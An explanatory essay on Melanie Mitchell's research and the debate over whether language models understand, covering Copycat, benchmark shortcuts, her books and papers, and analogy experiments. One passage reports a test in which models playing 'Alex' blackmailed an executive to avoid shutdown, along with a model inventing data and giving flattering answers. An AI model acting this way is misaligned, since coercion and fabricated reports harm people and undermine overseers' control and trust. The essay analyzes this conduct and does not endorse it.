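# Melanie Mitchell, David Krakauer and the debate over whether language models understand

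## Mitchell's work and her 2019 book

Melanie Mitchell is an American computer scientist who works on analogy, abstraction and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, a private research center in New Mexico. David Krakauer, an evolutionary theorist, became the institute's president in 2015. They have written two papers together that bear on whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, understand the language they produce. The first appeared in 2023 and the second, written with the neuroscientist John Krakauer, in 2026. The question matters in practice because people who rely on such a program want to know how it will behave in situations nobody has tested. Mitchell has argued since before ChatGPT existed that machines fail oddly in new situations because they do not grasp what their data mean.

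The Santa Fe Institute studies complex systems, such as ant colonies, immune systems, brains and economies. In each, many fairly simple parts interact, and the whole does things that no part could do alone. That background shows in how Mitchell and Krakauer think about minds.

A large language model (from here on, a language model) is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers, arranged in layers, that turns an input into a prediction. During training, the network receives a passage of ordinary text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers slightly so that the actual next word would have received a higher probability. After an enormous number of these adjustments, over a large share of the text on the internet, the network can continue almost any passage plausibly. Developers usually train it further to converse, follow instructions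 or reason in steps. Nobody enters definitions of words like "hat" or "bridge", and the network acquires whatever information it has about bridges because that information improves its predictions.

### Copycat and the case for analogy

Mitchell was teaching high school math in New York when she read *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter's book on how something like intelligence could emerge from something like a brain. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies* (2021), she had taken only a few computer science courses when she tracked Hofstadter down and talked him into giving her an internship. In 1984 she followed him to the University of Michigan. She finished her doctorate there in 1990 under Hofstadter and John Holland, the computer scientist best known for genetic algorithms, which search for solutions by imitating natural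 selection.

Her doctoral project was Copycat, a program for puzzles like this one: if the string abc changes to abd, what does pqr change to?

Most people say pqs, but other answers fit the evidence just as well. "Replace the last letter with d" gives pqd, and "replace every c with d" leaves pqr unchanged. People pass over these because they see abc as a short run of the alphabet whose last letter has moved up a step, and they see pqr as the same kind of run.

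Copycat has to arrive at that way of seeing, and Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, describes the four parts of the program that make this possible. A network of concepts holds what the program knows at the start, such as what a successor or a group is. A workspace holds the strings and any structure the program has found in them so far. Small agents, acting partly at random, build that structure and sometimes tear it down. A number called the temperature measures how coherent the structure is. The temperature falls as the structure becomes more coherent, which makes the agents act less randomly.

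On the pqr puzzle, an agent might find that b follows a. This activates the concept of a successor, and more agents then look for successors and find them in both strings. Once both strings look like runs, the program pairs c with r as the end letters, the temperature falls, and the program replaces r with its successor, s.

Harder puzzles need what Hofstadter called conceptual slippage. To turn ppqqrr into ppqqss, a solver has to treat a pair of letters the way it treated a single letter before. The string xyz is difficult because z has no successor. Most people wrap around to the start of the alphabet and answer xya. Copycat had no concept of a circular alphabet, and one of its answers was wyz, which makes sense if xyz is seen as a mirror image of abc, so that the first letter moves back one place instead of the last letter moving forward.

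Mitchell also gave the puzzles to people. In *Can GPT-3 Make Analogies?* (2020), she recalled that the program's preferences largely matched theirs, though people could solve far more problems in this domain than Copycat could. Copycat also never learned a concept, because Mitchell had built its concept network by hand. No one knew how to scale the design up to domains that people care about.

Two ideas outlasted the program. The first came from complexity science. Copycat has no central reasoner, and *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence* (2021), a workshop report, presents it as a case of collective intelligence, like that of insect colonies and immune systems. The second is Mitchell's view that people make analogies constantly and mostly without noticing, not just on school tests. Someone who hears a friend's story and replies that the same thing happened to them has mapped one situation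 onto another. Her favorite illustration is the word "bridge". A vision program in 2021 could label a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge, but a person can also understand a bridge loan, the bridge of a song or bridging the gender gap, and can make a bridge from the couch to the coffee table with one leg. On this view, a concept is something a person can extend to cases unlike any they have seen before, and understanding consists largely in doing so.

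### Benchmarks, shortcuts and the Eliza effect

AI researchers mostly measure progress with benchmarks, fixed sets of test items that let them compare a system with other systems or with people. A score is evidence of an ability only if the system uses that ability to get the right answers. Sometimes it gets them through a shortcut instead, a pattern that the test's makers accidentally left in the items.

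One of Mitchell's examples is RAVEN, a set of 70,000 puzzles that a research group generated by computer in 2019 to train and test neural networks. The puzzles follow the intelligence test known as Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test taker sees a three-by-three grid of figures with one square blank and picks the missing figure from eight candidates. College students got about 84% right and the group's best network got 60%, and other groups soon did better than that. Another team then examined how the wrong answers had been made. The first group had created each of the seven by changing a single attribute of the right answer, such as its shape or size. The right answer therefore matches most of the candidates on every attribute, and one can pick it out without looking at the grid. The team trained a network on the candidates alone, and it scored about 90%, where guessing gives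 12.5%.

Because of this, a high score on RAVEN could no longer count as evidence of reasoning about grids, although the earlier networks may not have used the trick.

People tend to credit a machine with understanding because its language or behavior seems human. This bias is called the Eliza effect, after ELIZA, a program that the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. ELIZA played a psychotherapist, mainly by turning users' statements back into questions. It had no model of what users were telling it, but some confided in it anyway. Ordinary vocabulary reinforces this bias. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), another workshop report, summarizes a talk in which Mitchell pointed out that it is natural to describe a program that extracts information from texts as "reading" them. She said this can easily lead people to believe that the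 program does what human readers do.

### *A Guide for Thinking Humans*

Mitchell's *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019) is a survey of the field for general readers. It begins with a meeting at Google in May 2014, where Hofstadter told about twenty engineers, many of whom saw him as a hero, that he was terrified.

Chess was the first thing to shake Hofstadter. In 1979 he had guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. But in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching ahead through vast numbers of moves. A music program called EMI, by the composer David Cope, disturbed him more. It wrote pieces in the style of Chopin, and when a pianist played one of them alongside a little-known real mazurka at the Eastman School of Music, many of the faculty took the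 imitation for the original. Hofstadter feared that creativity and feeling might prove trivial, a "bag of tricks" that a small chip could run. He was not afraid that machines would turn on people.

The engineers were baffled, and Mitchell was confused for a different reason. Several of the engineers expected human-level AI within thirty years, while she had thought it would not come within a hundred. She now wondered whether she had underestimated the machines.

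The book is her attempt to find out, and her answer is mostly no. She grants AI's successes, including image recognition, machine translation, IBM's quiz-show winner Watson and the Go program AlphaGo. But each of these systems had mastered a narrow task, and small changes to the task could make it fail. Two of the book's examples also appear in Mitchell's *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* (2019), an essay first published in the New York Times in November 2018. Programs that had learned to play a video game at a superhuman level failed when experimenters moved the on-screen paddle or changed the background color, though a human player would adjust in moments. Programs that answered questions about a passage of text gave wrong answers when someone added a short, irrelevant snippet to the end. Machines had already outscored people on SQuAD, a popular benchmark for this kind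 of question answering.

These systems date from about 2016 to 2018, so their failures are not direct evidence about later ones. Mitchell's diagnosis was that the game program had a very good policy for pressing buttons, but nothing in it corresponded to "paddle" or "ball" in the sense that would let a person keep playing.

For the missing ingredient she borrowed a phrase from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who wondered in 1986 whether AI would ever "crash the barrier of meaning". The barrier is the gap between processing data and grasping what it means, and it supplies the title of the book's last part. Saying exactly what lies on the far side is harder. In October 2018 Mitchell and two colleagues brought thirty researchers to Santa Fe to discuss it. As Mitchell reported in *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* (2020), they declined to define understanding and listed things that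 go with it in living creatures:

- early knowledge of objects, causes and other minds
- the ability to abstract from a few examples
- causal models that support prediction
- awareness of one's own thinking
- perhaps a body

One participant objected that anyone who believes understanding is a single unified process should provide evidence for it. Mitchell's closing questions included whether machines might understand differently from humans, and she and Krakauer returned to the subject with that question in 2023.

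Mitchell gave no date for human-level AI in 2019. She wrote that AI was far from general intelligence and that she did not believe "superintelligence" was "anywhere on the horizon". In the newspaper essay she had gone further and said she was certain that the latest forecasts would fall short, including one by Shane Legg of the AI company DeepMind that human-level AI would arrive in the mid-2020s.

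### Four fallacies, and a reply to them

Why do experts keep getting this wrong? AI has gone through repeated "springs" of optimism and money and "winters" of disappointment. (When Mitchell graduated in 1990, in one of the winters, someone advised her to keep the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.) Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, puts the cycle down partly to four fallacies:

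1. *Narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence.* People take success at one task for a first step toward general ability, which the engineer Stuart Dreyfus likened to claiming that the first monkey up a tree was making progress toward the moon.
2. *Easy things are easy and hard things are hard.* What people do without thinking, such as walking down a crowded sidewalk, has proved harder for machines than chess or Go.
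3. *The lure of wishful mnemonics.* Researchers name programs and benchmarks after human abilities ("reading comprehension", say), and then the public, and sometimes the researchers, believe the names.
4. *Intelligence is all in the brain.* Most AI research assumes that a mind can do without a body, although a good deal of evidence ties human thought to perception, movement and emotion.

Some readers who worry about the dangers of advanced AI disagreed with the paper. One of them fully accepted its account of the third fallacy but disputed parts of the rest.

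This critic answered the first with GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which looks like at least a step toward generality. Mitchell had tried this herself and found that GPT-3 solved some of the letter puzzles after one to three worked examples, but not without any. She thought that needing examples defeated the purpose, since people make analogies without studying examples first. Both readings of this behavior are reasonable, but they differ on whether to judge GPT-3 against earlier machines or against people.

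The objection to the second fallacy was that if chess and Go turned out to be easy for machines, mathematics and physics might be easy too. This extends Mitchell's argument more than it contradicts it, because her own list of things that had proved relatively easy for machines already includes complex mathematical problems. But it makes her argument less reassuring, because a machine might get a long way in science before anyone had worked out how to give it common sense.

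The fourth fallacy drew the most criticism, and it is the weakest of the four. The idea of "embodied cognition" is vague. By 2021 some networks already combined images with text, and others perceived and acted in simulated worlds, so it is unclear what a machine would have to lack to count as disembodied. Evidence about human brains and bodies can show that a machine without a body is unlikely to think the way people do, but not that there is no other way to be intelligent. Mitchell was more careful in conversation than in the paper. She told Quanta Magazine that whether AI needs a body was "the million-dollar question", and offered her yes as an intuition.

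Another complaint, and a fair one, was that skeptics like Mitchell never put numbers on their forecasts, which makes them hard to prove wrong. About the closest she came was the figure of a hundred years in the book's prologue, which she presents as a belief she had begun to question.

Machines can now do some of the things Mitchell thought they could not. The book's part on language opens with a story about a man who orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. A reader knows at once that he didn't eat it, but the programs of 2019 had no reliable way of working that out. Mitchell wrote a new preface for the 2025 reissue. According to SuperSummary's *Artificial Intelligence*, a study guide to the book, she acknowledges there that ChatGPT can answer commonsense questions about unfamiliar stories. It can also describe complex images, though she caught it making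 false and contradictory statements about photographs.

She credits these advances largely to more data and computing power, applied to the same kind of neural network that the book describes. This is hard to reconcile with her earlier views. In 2018 Mitchell thought that getting past the barrier would probably require moving away from ever bigger networks and more data, and in 2021 she doubted that systems like GPT-3 would learn to abstract, however much text they were trained on. Either this part of the barrier was easier to get past than she had supposed, or a machine can answer the hamburger question without getting past it.

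## The 2023 paper: two camps and several kinds of understanding

For most of AI's history, researchers broadly agreed that their programs did not understand the data they processed. Face-recognition software, for example, could match two photographs without knowing that a face is part of a body. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) describe how this agreement broke down once language models could hold a conversation. Most of the paper surveys other people's arguments, but Mitchell and Krakauer end by proposing that machines may understand in ways that people do not.

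### The two camps

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, was among the most outspoken people who thought that language models understand. Talking with LaMDA, a Google model trained on text and then on dialogue, convinced him that such systems "in a very real sense understand a wide range of concepts". He accused people who rejected such claims of "AI denialism". However, a good conversation is weak evidence of understanding, because people tend to attribute understanding to machines that show even slight signs of it, a tendency known as the Eliza effect.

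Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued on more theoretical grounds that a word's meaning comes largely from its conceptual role, or how the concept relates to other concepts. For example, someone who knows how "uncle" connects to "brother", "parent" and "child" knows nearly everything about what the word means, without having to study what uncles look like. A network that has learned such connections from text might therefore have learned much of what the words mean.

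On the other side, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model trained to predict words learns only the form of language, because meaning connects that form to something outside the text, which the model never encounters. Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun wrote that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence, even if its training lasted "until the heat death of the universe". Mitchell and Krakauer illustrate this camp's view with the word "tickle", which people understand by connecting it to a sensation. In 2021, Mitchell leaned toward thinking that AI needs a body, but in a 2026 interview with Benjamin Riley, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, she called herself agnostic about it.

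Each camp's argument is strongest for a different kind of word. Most words are somewhere between "uncle" and "tickle", so both arguments could be right about part of the vocabulary. Browning and LeCun's claim is about systems trained only on language, so it might not apply to the many models that developers now train on images and sound as well as text.

Mitchell and Krakauer cite one item from a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers. It asked whether some model trained only on text, with enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of the 480 researchers who responded, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. The item concerned what is possible in principle, so someone could agree with it and still think that the models of 2022 understood nothing. Because the statement is weak, it is more surprising that 49% disagreed than that 51% agreed.

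### What happened to BERT's score

Those who credited models with understanding could also point to benchmarks. Google's PaLM often matched or beat people on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tasks. One of the tasks is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, which seems to require understanding both. Mitchell and Krakauer respond with a case where a similar score turned out to be little evidence of understanding.

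The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task presents a short argument and two statements, and the test taker picks the statement that is consistent with the argument. In one item, the argument is that felons should be allowed to vote, because a person who stole a car at 17 should not be barred from full citizenship for life. One statement is that grand theft auto is a felony, and the other is that it isn't. The argument makes sense only if stealing a car is a felony, so the first is correct. BERT, a Google model trained to fill in hidden words, scored close to human level on the task.

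A research group then noticed that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped predict which one was correct. When the group altered the items so that these words no longer predicted the answer, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of random guessing. A person who had followed the argument about felons would have done about equally well on both versions, so the drop is good evidence that BERT had relied on a shortcut.

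The BERT result is not evidence that later and much larger models rely on the same shortcut. Mitchell and Krakauer suspect that the problem gets worse with size, because a model with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers can pick up correlations that no person would notice. Perhaps any test contains enough of them for a near-perfect score without humanlike understanding, but that claim is hard to disprove. If an undiscovered shortcut can explain any success, no score can count as evidence of understanding. More usefully, the researchers who tested BERT identified a particular shortcut, removed it and tested again.

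### Concepts and modes of understanding

Mitchell and Krakauer admit that "humanlike understanding" has no rigorous definition, but they think it rests on concepts, not just correlations. They describe concepts as mental models of things, situations, events and oneself that include knowledge of what causes what. With such a model, a person can work out what would have happened if things had gone differently, test a guess by changing something in the world, or explain the matter to someone else.

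Their example comes from astronomy. Ptolemy predicted the positions of the planets with epicycles, circles whose centers move along other circles. Adding more circles can fit almost any path but doesn't explain it. Kepler replaced them with a single ellipse for each planet, and Newton explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also accounts for the tides and falling stones. Mitchell and Krakauer think human understanding generally moves in this direction, toward small models that need little data and make causes clear. In this comparison, a language model resembles a very large version of Ptolemy's system.

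The comparison slightly overstates how well people understand the world. Astronomers took about 1,500 years to get from Ptolemy's theory to Newton's, and most people predict the sunrise without using either. Mitchell and Krakauer mention a long-standing criticism of quantum mechanics, that it lets physicists calculate without giving them conceptual understanding. Physicists rely on it anyway, so a lack of this kind of understanding does not by itself make predictions unreliable.

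The paper then reduces the debate to three questions:

1. Is it a category error to talk about understanding in a language model? (A category error treats something as a kind of thing that it isn't, like asking how much Tuesday weighs.)
2. Do these models form something like human concepts without any physical experience, and do larger models form better ones?
3. If they don't, can their huge systems of correlations do the same work as human understanding, or even support kinds of reasoning that people have no access to?

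Mitchell and Krakauer develop their proposal from the third question, whether it still makes sense to call correlations "spurious" when a system uses them to predict better than any person can. Their examples are DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays chess, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Both seem to bring an "alien" kind of intuition to their subjects. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that AI may have produced new modes of understanding, each suited to certain problems, much as different species are suited to different environments. They expect large statistical models to do best where there is a great deal of recorded knowledge and performance is what counts, and people to do best where knowledge is limited and the causal mechanisms are strong.

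That forecast can be checked, but the idea of modes is much vaguer. Mitchell and Krakauer do not give a definition of understanding that covers all the modes, or a test for telling them apart. When a model fails at something people find easy, one can always attribute the failure to a different mode. They could have started from their own account of human understanding, since researchers can measure how much data a system needs, or how well it copes when someone changes a cause.

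AlphaZero and AlphaFold are also odd examples for a paper about language models. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so it could try a move and see the result, which is more like running an experiment than absorbing correlations from text. Calling what AlphaFold does a mode of understanding comes close to the mistake Mitchell warned about in 2021, naming programs after human abilities, though she and Krakauer do hedge, and in one place they put "understanding" in quotation marks.

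### Three attempts to say what understanding is

In *Large Language Models* (2023), Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues count Mitchell and Krakauer among the critics of language models. They complain that critics who deny these models "real" understanding rarely explain what it would be. Many of those critics rely on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules, and the room as a whole seems to understand the language. Van Dijk and colleagues reply that nobody outside would notice if a fluent speaker took over.

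We can't look inside other people either. When someone runs toward a bus stop, we assume they want to catch the bus, which lets us predict that they will wave at the driver. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, among others, van Dijk and colleagues hold that such assumptions are justified because they are useful. Thinking of a chatbot as knowing one thing and confusing two others can be useful in the same way. Such assumptions would not help much with landing a Mars rover, for which engineers need a physical model.

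The pragmatic view is sensible, but it does not remove Mitchell's worry that people who credit a machine with understanding predict it badly. They see it solve a problem and expect it to solve the same problem when it is reworded. If she is right, the pragmatic view counts against talk of understanding, at least for some purposes. Van Dijk and colleagues do not specify how good the predictions have to be.

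A stricter standard comes from Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*. They praise the 2023 paper as a survey, note that it has no definition of its own, and supply one that applies to people and machines alike. Nobody simply understands, they point out; a person understands arithmetic, or magnetism. So they represent a subject as a set of questions, with a probability of asking each one and a rule that scores every answer from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 0 is "ridiculous". A system understands the subject if it meets two conditions:

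- Its average score reaches a passing grade, such as 0.7.
- The probability of a ridiculous answer stays below a very small limit, such as 0.001.

Ordinary mistakes are allowed, and "I don't know" can be a good answer. (It would score well on an unsolved problem and badly on one plus one.)

The second condition is hard to meet. For a system to have a 95% chance of getting through 100 questions without a ridiculous answer, it can give one only about once in 2,000 questions. To be 95% confident that it meets this limit, a tester would have to ask nearly 6,000 random questions and get no ridiculous answers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest asking for explanations as well, because a good explanation implies that the system could answer many similar questions. They judged that the models of 2024 passed on very narrow subjects, such as the capitals of countries, but not on broader ones.

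This definition offers a way to measure the bizarre errors that concern Mitchell. But the result depends on who chooses the questions. BERT might have passed on the original set of arguments and would certainly have failed on the altered one. The definition also treats two systems with the same score as equals, however they got their answers. That is reasonable as long as the questions stay within the subject. If they don't, how each system works may matter a great deal, and the idea of different modes starts to look useful again.

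Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, look for understanding inside the network instead. Drawing on research that tries to reverse-engineer a model's computations, they distinguish three levels of understanding. At the lowest level, a model has a single internal representation for the many descriptions of one thing. At the next, it connects these representations into facts and tracks changes. At the highest, it has learned a compact rule that replaces a long list of memorized cases.

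Their main example of the first level is a pattern of activity that researchers found in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded strongly only to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input was a name, a description, a sentence in another language or a picture, though similar landmarks might activate it weakly. After the researchers forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by saying it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This is much better evidence than a correlation, because changing the pattern changed what the model wrote.

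Still, recognizing one famous bridge is not enough for a concept in Mitchell's sense, which would also have to cover a bridge loan. Another pattern in the same model comes somewhat closer, because it responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes.

The evidence for the highest level includes a phenomenon called grokking, in which a network mostly memorizes its training examples for a long time and then suddenly begins to solve new ones. The network's internal workings usually become simpler as this happens. Mitchell and Krakauer similarly described the progress from epicycles to gravity as compression, but a network can find a compact rule without finding a cause.

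Beckmann and Queloz think that a model uses compact rules alongside memorized fragments and crude rules of thumb, often at the same time. They do not conclude that models understand as people do. Their account makes the phrase "modes of understanding" somewhat more specific than it was in 2023. It might also explain why a model can do well on one problem and badly on a similar one, if different mechanisms handle the two.

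### Mind or library?

None of these replies would satisfy someone who thinks "understanding" is the wrong word for a language model. Mitchell has pursued that possibility mainly in essays for general readers. Her *Science* column *The metaphors of artificial intelligence* (Mitchell, 2024) discusses the comparisons people use for these systems. On the podcast Many Minds (2026), she discussed seven of them, including a parrot, a role player, a crowd and a blurry JPEG (a compressed image that has lost some detail).

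Mitchell mainly criticizes the habit of describing AI as a mind. The education researcher Neil Selwyn summarizes her column in the National Education Policy Center's *AI … Minding Our Language*. He takes her point to be that such language makes people more willing to let a chatbot replace a counselor, or to take its result on a human IQ test seriously. In *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, Mitchell traces the habit partly to the name "artificial intelligence", which could be called the field's "original sin". Two of the field's founders, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, had preferred "complex information processing".

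The essay also discusses how Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, has defended training AI on copyrighted books by comparing it to a person learning from textbooks. Mitchell replies that nobody could make that case for a library. This is a good answer to Nadella, but companies have other defenses. In 2015 a US appeals court ruled that Google could scan millions of books to make them searchable, and the ruling did not depend on the idea that Google's computers had read them.

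*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) proposes grouping large models with writing, print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies rather than with minds. All of these let people use information that other people have gathered. A market price, for example, sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know but leaves out most of the detail, and a language model does something similar with text. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing with thousands of earlier applicants through a machine. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025), a co-author, more bluntly called the models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

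They do not mean this to belittle AI. They think large models could matter as much as earlier technologies of this kind, such as print, which helped bring about the French Revolution. In their account, intelligent agents perceive and act on a changing world, build and revise models of it, and come up with new goals, and large models do not. They see no reason in principle why a machine could not do these things someday, but they deny that making language models larger will produce one that does.

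Mitchell's sympathies are fairly clear. In a 2025 review of a book by the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield, she wrote that it would be strange to say that the Library of Congress "knows" more than any human alive. It would be, but a language model, unlike the library, can sometimes answer a question that none of the library's books answers. Farrell and colleagues allow for this by comparing models to markets as well as libraries, since a market can arrive at a price that no individual had in mind.

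Two pieces from 2025 apply this way of thinking to stories about deceitful machines. In *Why AI chatbots lie to us*, Mitchell (2025) describes a colleague who asked Claude to collect data from a website and got back a neatly formatted file of invented data. She also describes a test in which Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, told various models to play "Alex", an AI with access to a company's email and the goal of advancing American industrial competitiveness. The emails included a plan to replace Alex and evidence that the chief executive was having an affair. In almost every case she describes, the model threatened the executive to avoid being shut down.

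Mitchell doubts that fear or ambition caused the blackmail. Models learn from human writing to continue in whatever role a prompt sets up, and science fiction is full of AIs that fight being switched off. The testers had also put all the elements of a blackmail plot close together, as Anthropic acknowledged. For invented data and empty praise, she also blames a later stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers. People tend to prefer agreeable answers, so the model learns to give them. Her account is plausible and simpler than one that gives the model humanlike motives. But both accounts predict blackmail in Anthropic's scenario, so choosing between them would require testing models in situations that don't read like a story.

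In September 2025, Mitchell criticized the columnist Thomas Friedman, who had warned of approaching superintelligence and called for the United States and China to regulate AI together. The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI* reports her view that his examples, such as an AI teaching itself a new language, had ordinary explanations in the training data. She also supported regulation, but wanted it to be based on facts.

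The library comparison is least convincing for AI agents, which are language models that developers connect to tools such as a web browser or an email account and run in a loop. The model proposes a step, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new input. Unlike a library, such a system responds to a changing world and acts on it, which is part of what Farrell and colleagues require of an intelligent agent. Knowing what goal the system has been given is much more useful for predicting what it will do with a company's email than knowing whose writing it summarizes. By van Dijk and colleagues' standard, that is a good reason to treat it as an agent. Even if Mitchell is right that the model playing Alex was only playing a role, a blackmail email sent in that role would be just as harmful.

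Mitchell takes the danger seriously. In the column on chatbots, she agrees with researchers who say that nobody should build fully autonomous agents and that people must always supervise AI systems. But her 2026 essay treats agents mainly as another thing that encourages people to think of AI as a mind. That does not answer the objection, which is about what these systems do.

Farrell and colleagues could give a better answer using their comparison with bureaucracies. A tax office sends out demands, pursues people who don't pay and sometimes ruins someone by mistake, all without having a mind. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi point out that people have long treated bureaucracies and nations as though they were individual agents. If AI agents are like bureaucracies, calling them minds may still be a category error, but it is much harder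 to argue that they aren't agents.

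## Experiments on analogy and abstract reasoning

In December 2025 Mitchell told an audience at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, that people who test AI should learn from people who study babies and animals. Psychologists have long had to work out what goes on in minds that cannot explain themselves, and some of them have been badly fooled. Her write-up of the lecture, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, sets out six principles, which Mitchell also published in *AI Magazine* in 2026:

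1. Watch for your own tendency to see human traits in babies, animals and machines.
2. Doubt other people's hypotheses and your own, and run control experiments to test other explanations.
3. Vary the test items to find out whether an ability is robust and general.
4. Be curious about how the system gets its answers.
5. Distinguish performance, which is what a system does on a test, from competence, the underlying ability that the test aims to measure.
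6. Analyze the errors, and welcome negative results.

The case of Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s, shows the value of control experiments. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof and seemed able to do arithmetic, read a clock and identify the composer of a piece of music. Skeptics suspected that his trainer was signaling to him. But Hans could still answer when the trainer was away, and an official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were real.

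The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then changed other conditions and found that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Neither condition should have mattered to a horse that could add. Hans had learned to stop tapping when he saw a slight, unintentional change in the questioner's expression. Sending the trainer away was also a control experiment, but it only ruled out help from the trainer.

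Settling a scientific question can take several rounds of experiments and challenges. In 2007 researchers reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill to one that pushed it down. A second group noticed in 2012 that the climbing puppet had bounced when it reached the top, and found that babies chose whichever puppet was paired with the bouncing. The first study's lead author disputed this with new experiments, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks this kind of exchange is too rare in AI, though her own work on letter puzzles has led to one.

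### Letter puzzles in altered alphabets

In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu of UCLA reported that GPT-3 matched or beat college students on several kinds of analogy problem. Some were letter puzzles like the ones Mitchell wrote the program Copycat to solve. Such puzzles have been in print since the 1980s, so GPT-3 might have relied on similar ones in its training text.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this possibility by changing the alphabet. Suppose e and m trade places, so the alphabet starts a b c d m f and later runs j k l e n. If abc changes to abd, what does jkl change to? In the ordinary alphabet the answer is jkm, but here e comes after l, so the answer is jke. In both cases the rule is to replace the last letter with the next one. Someone who understands the rule should have little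 trouble with the new alphabet, while a system that relies on having seen strings like jklm many times will probably get the answer wrong.

Lewis and Mitchell made alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and others that consisted of symbols. They gave analogy puzzles in these alphabets and the usual one to 263 people and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about as well in the strange alphabets as in the usual one, but the models' scores fell, especially with symbols. The gap was smaller on harder puzzles, mainly because people did badly on them too. In the hardest group, people got 26% right and GPT-4 got 20%.

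Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the altered puzzles test counting as well as analogy. Solving one requires finding each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models often count badly. So they gave 120 puzzles in a scrambled alphabet to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer programs. The model often wrote a program to look up the letters' positions without being told to, and it did about as well as people. Webb and colleagues grant that people don't solve the puzzles this way.

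Their reply relies on the difference between performance and competence, and it shows that GPT-4 could find the right rule in an alphabet it had probably never seen. It is less clear that counting had been the obstacle. The version of GPT-4 that ran programs usually reasoned at length before answering, while the researchers had told the ordinary version to give only the answer. Either running programs or reasoning at length could explain the improvement, and testing a version that reasoned at length without running programs would have helped to separate the two. Lewis and Mitchell had also found that the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in the altered alphabets, which is most of what the jkl puzzle requires.

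Counting is even less likely to explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. They used three-by-three grids of numbers with one blank to fill in. When the blank was always in the bottom right corner, as in the 2023 study, GPT-4 got 81% right and people got 72%. When the blank was in random positions, GPT-4 got only 48% and people got 77%, although GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine cases tested. Perhaps a program trained to predict what comes next is better at filling a blank at the end. Order also mattered with stories. In the 2023 study's data, GPT-4 picked the better of two analogous stories 16 times out of 18 when that story came first, and 11 out of 18 when it came second.

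Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) added children to the comparison in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* Mitchell coauthored the study, which was published in a journal in 2026. The researchers gave easier letter puzzles to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models. The puzzles used the ordinary alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of symbols. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

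| | Ordinary alphabet | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

GPT-4o did much better than the children with the ordinary alphabet but much worse with symbols. The models also gave some overly literal answers, which the children and adults never did. If ab changes to ac, most people change gh to gi, but the models sometimes answered gc, copying the c. Such answers made up 5% to 21% of each model's total.

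Difficulty with counting explains part of these results, since the models had more trouble finding a letter two places away than an adjacent one. But Claude 3.5 found neighboring letters about equally well in all three alphabets, and its score on the puzzles still fell from 68% to 46%.

The conditions differed slightly for people and models. The children saw Greek letters, while the models read the letters' names ("alpha", "beta"). Stevenson and colleagues also limited the models' answers to ten tokens, a few words at most, which left no room to work through a puzzle in writing. None of the three studies included a reasoning model, meaning a model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The studies are good evidence that the models of 2022 to 2024 depended on familiar alphabets when they had to answer at once, but weak evidence about the models people use now.

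### ConceptARC and right answers for the wrong reasons

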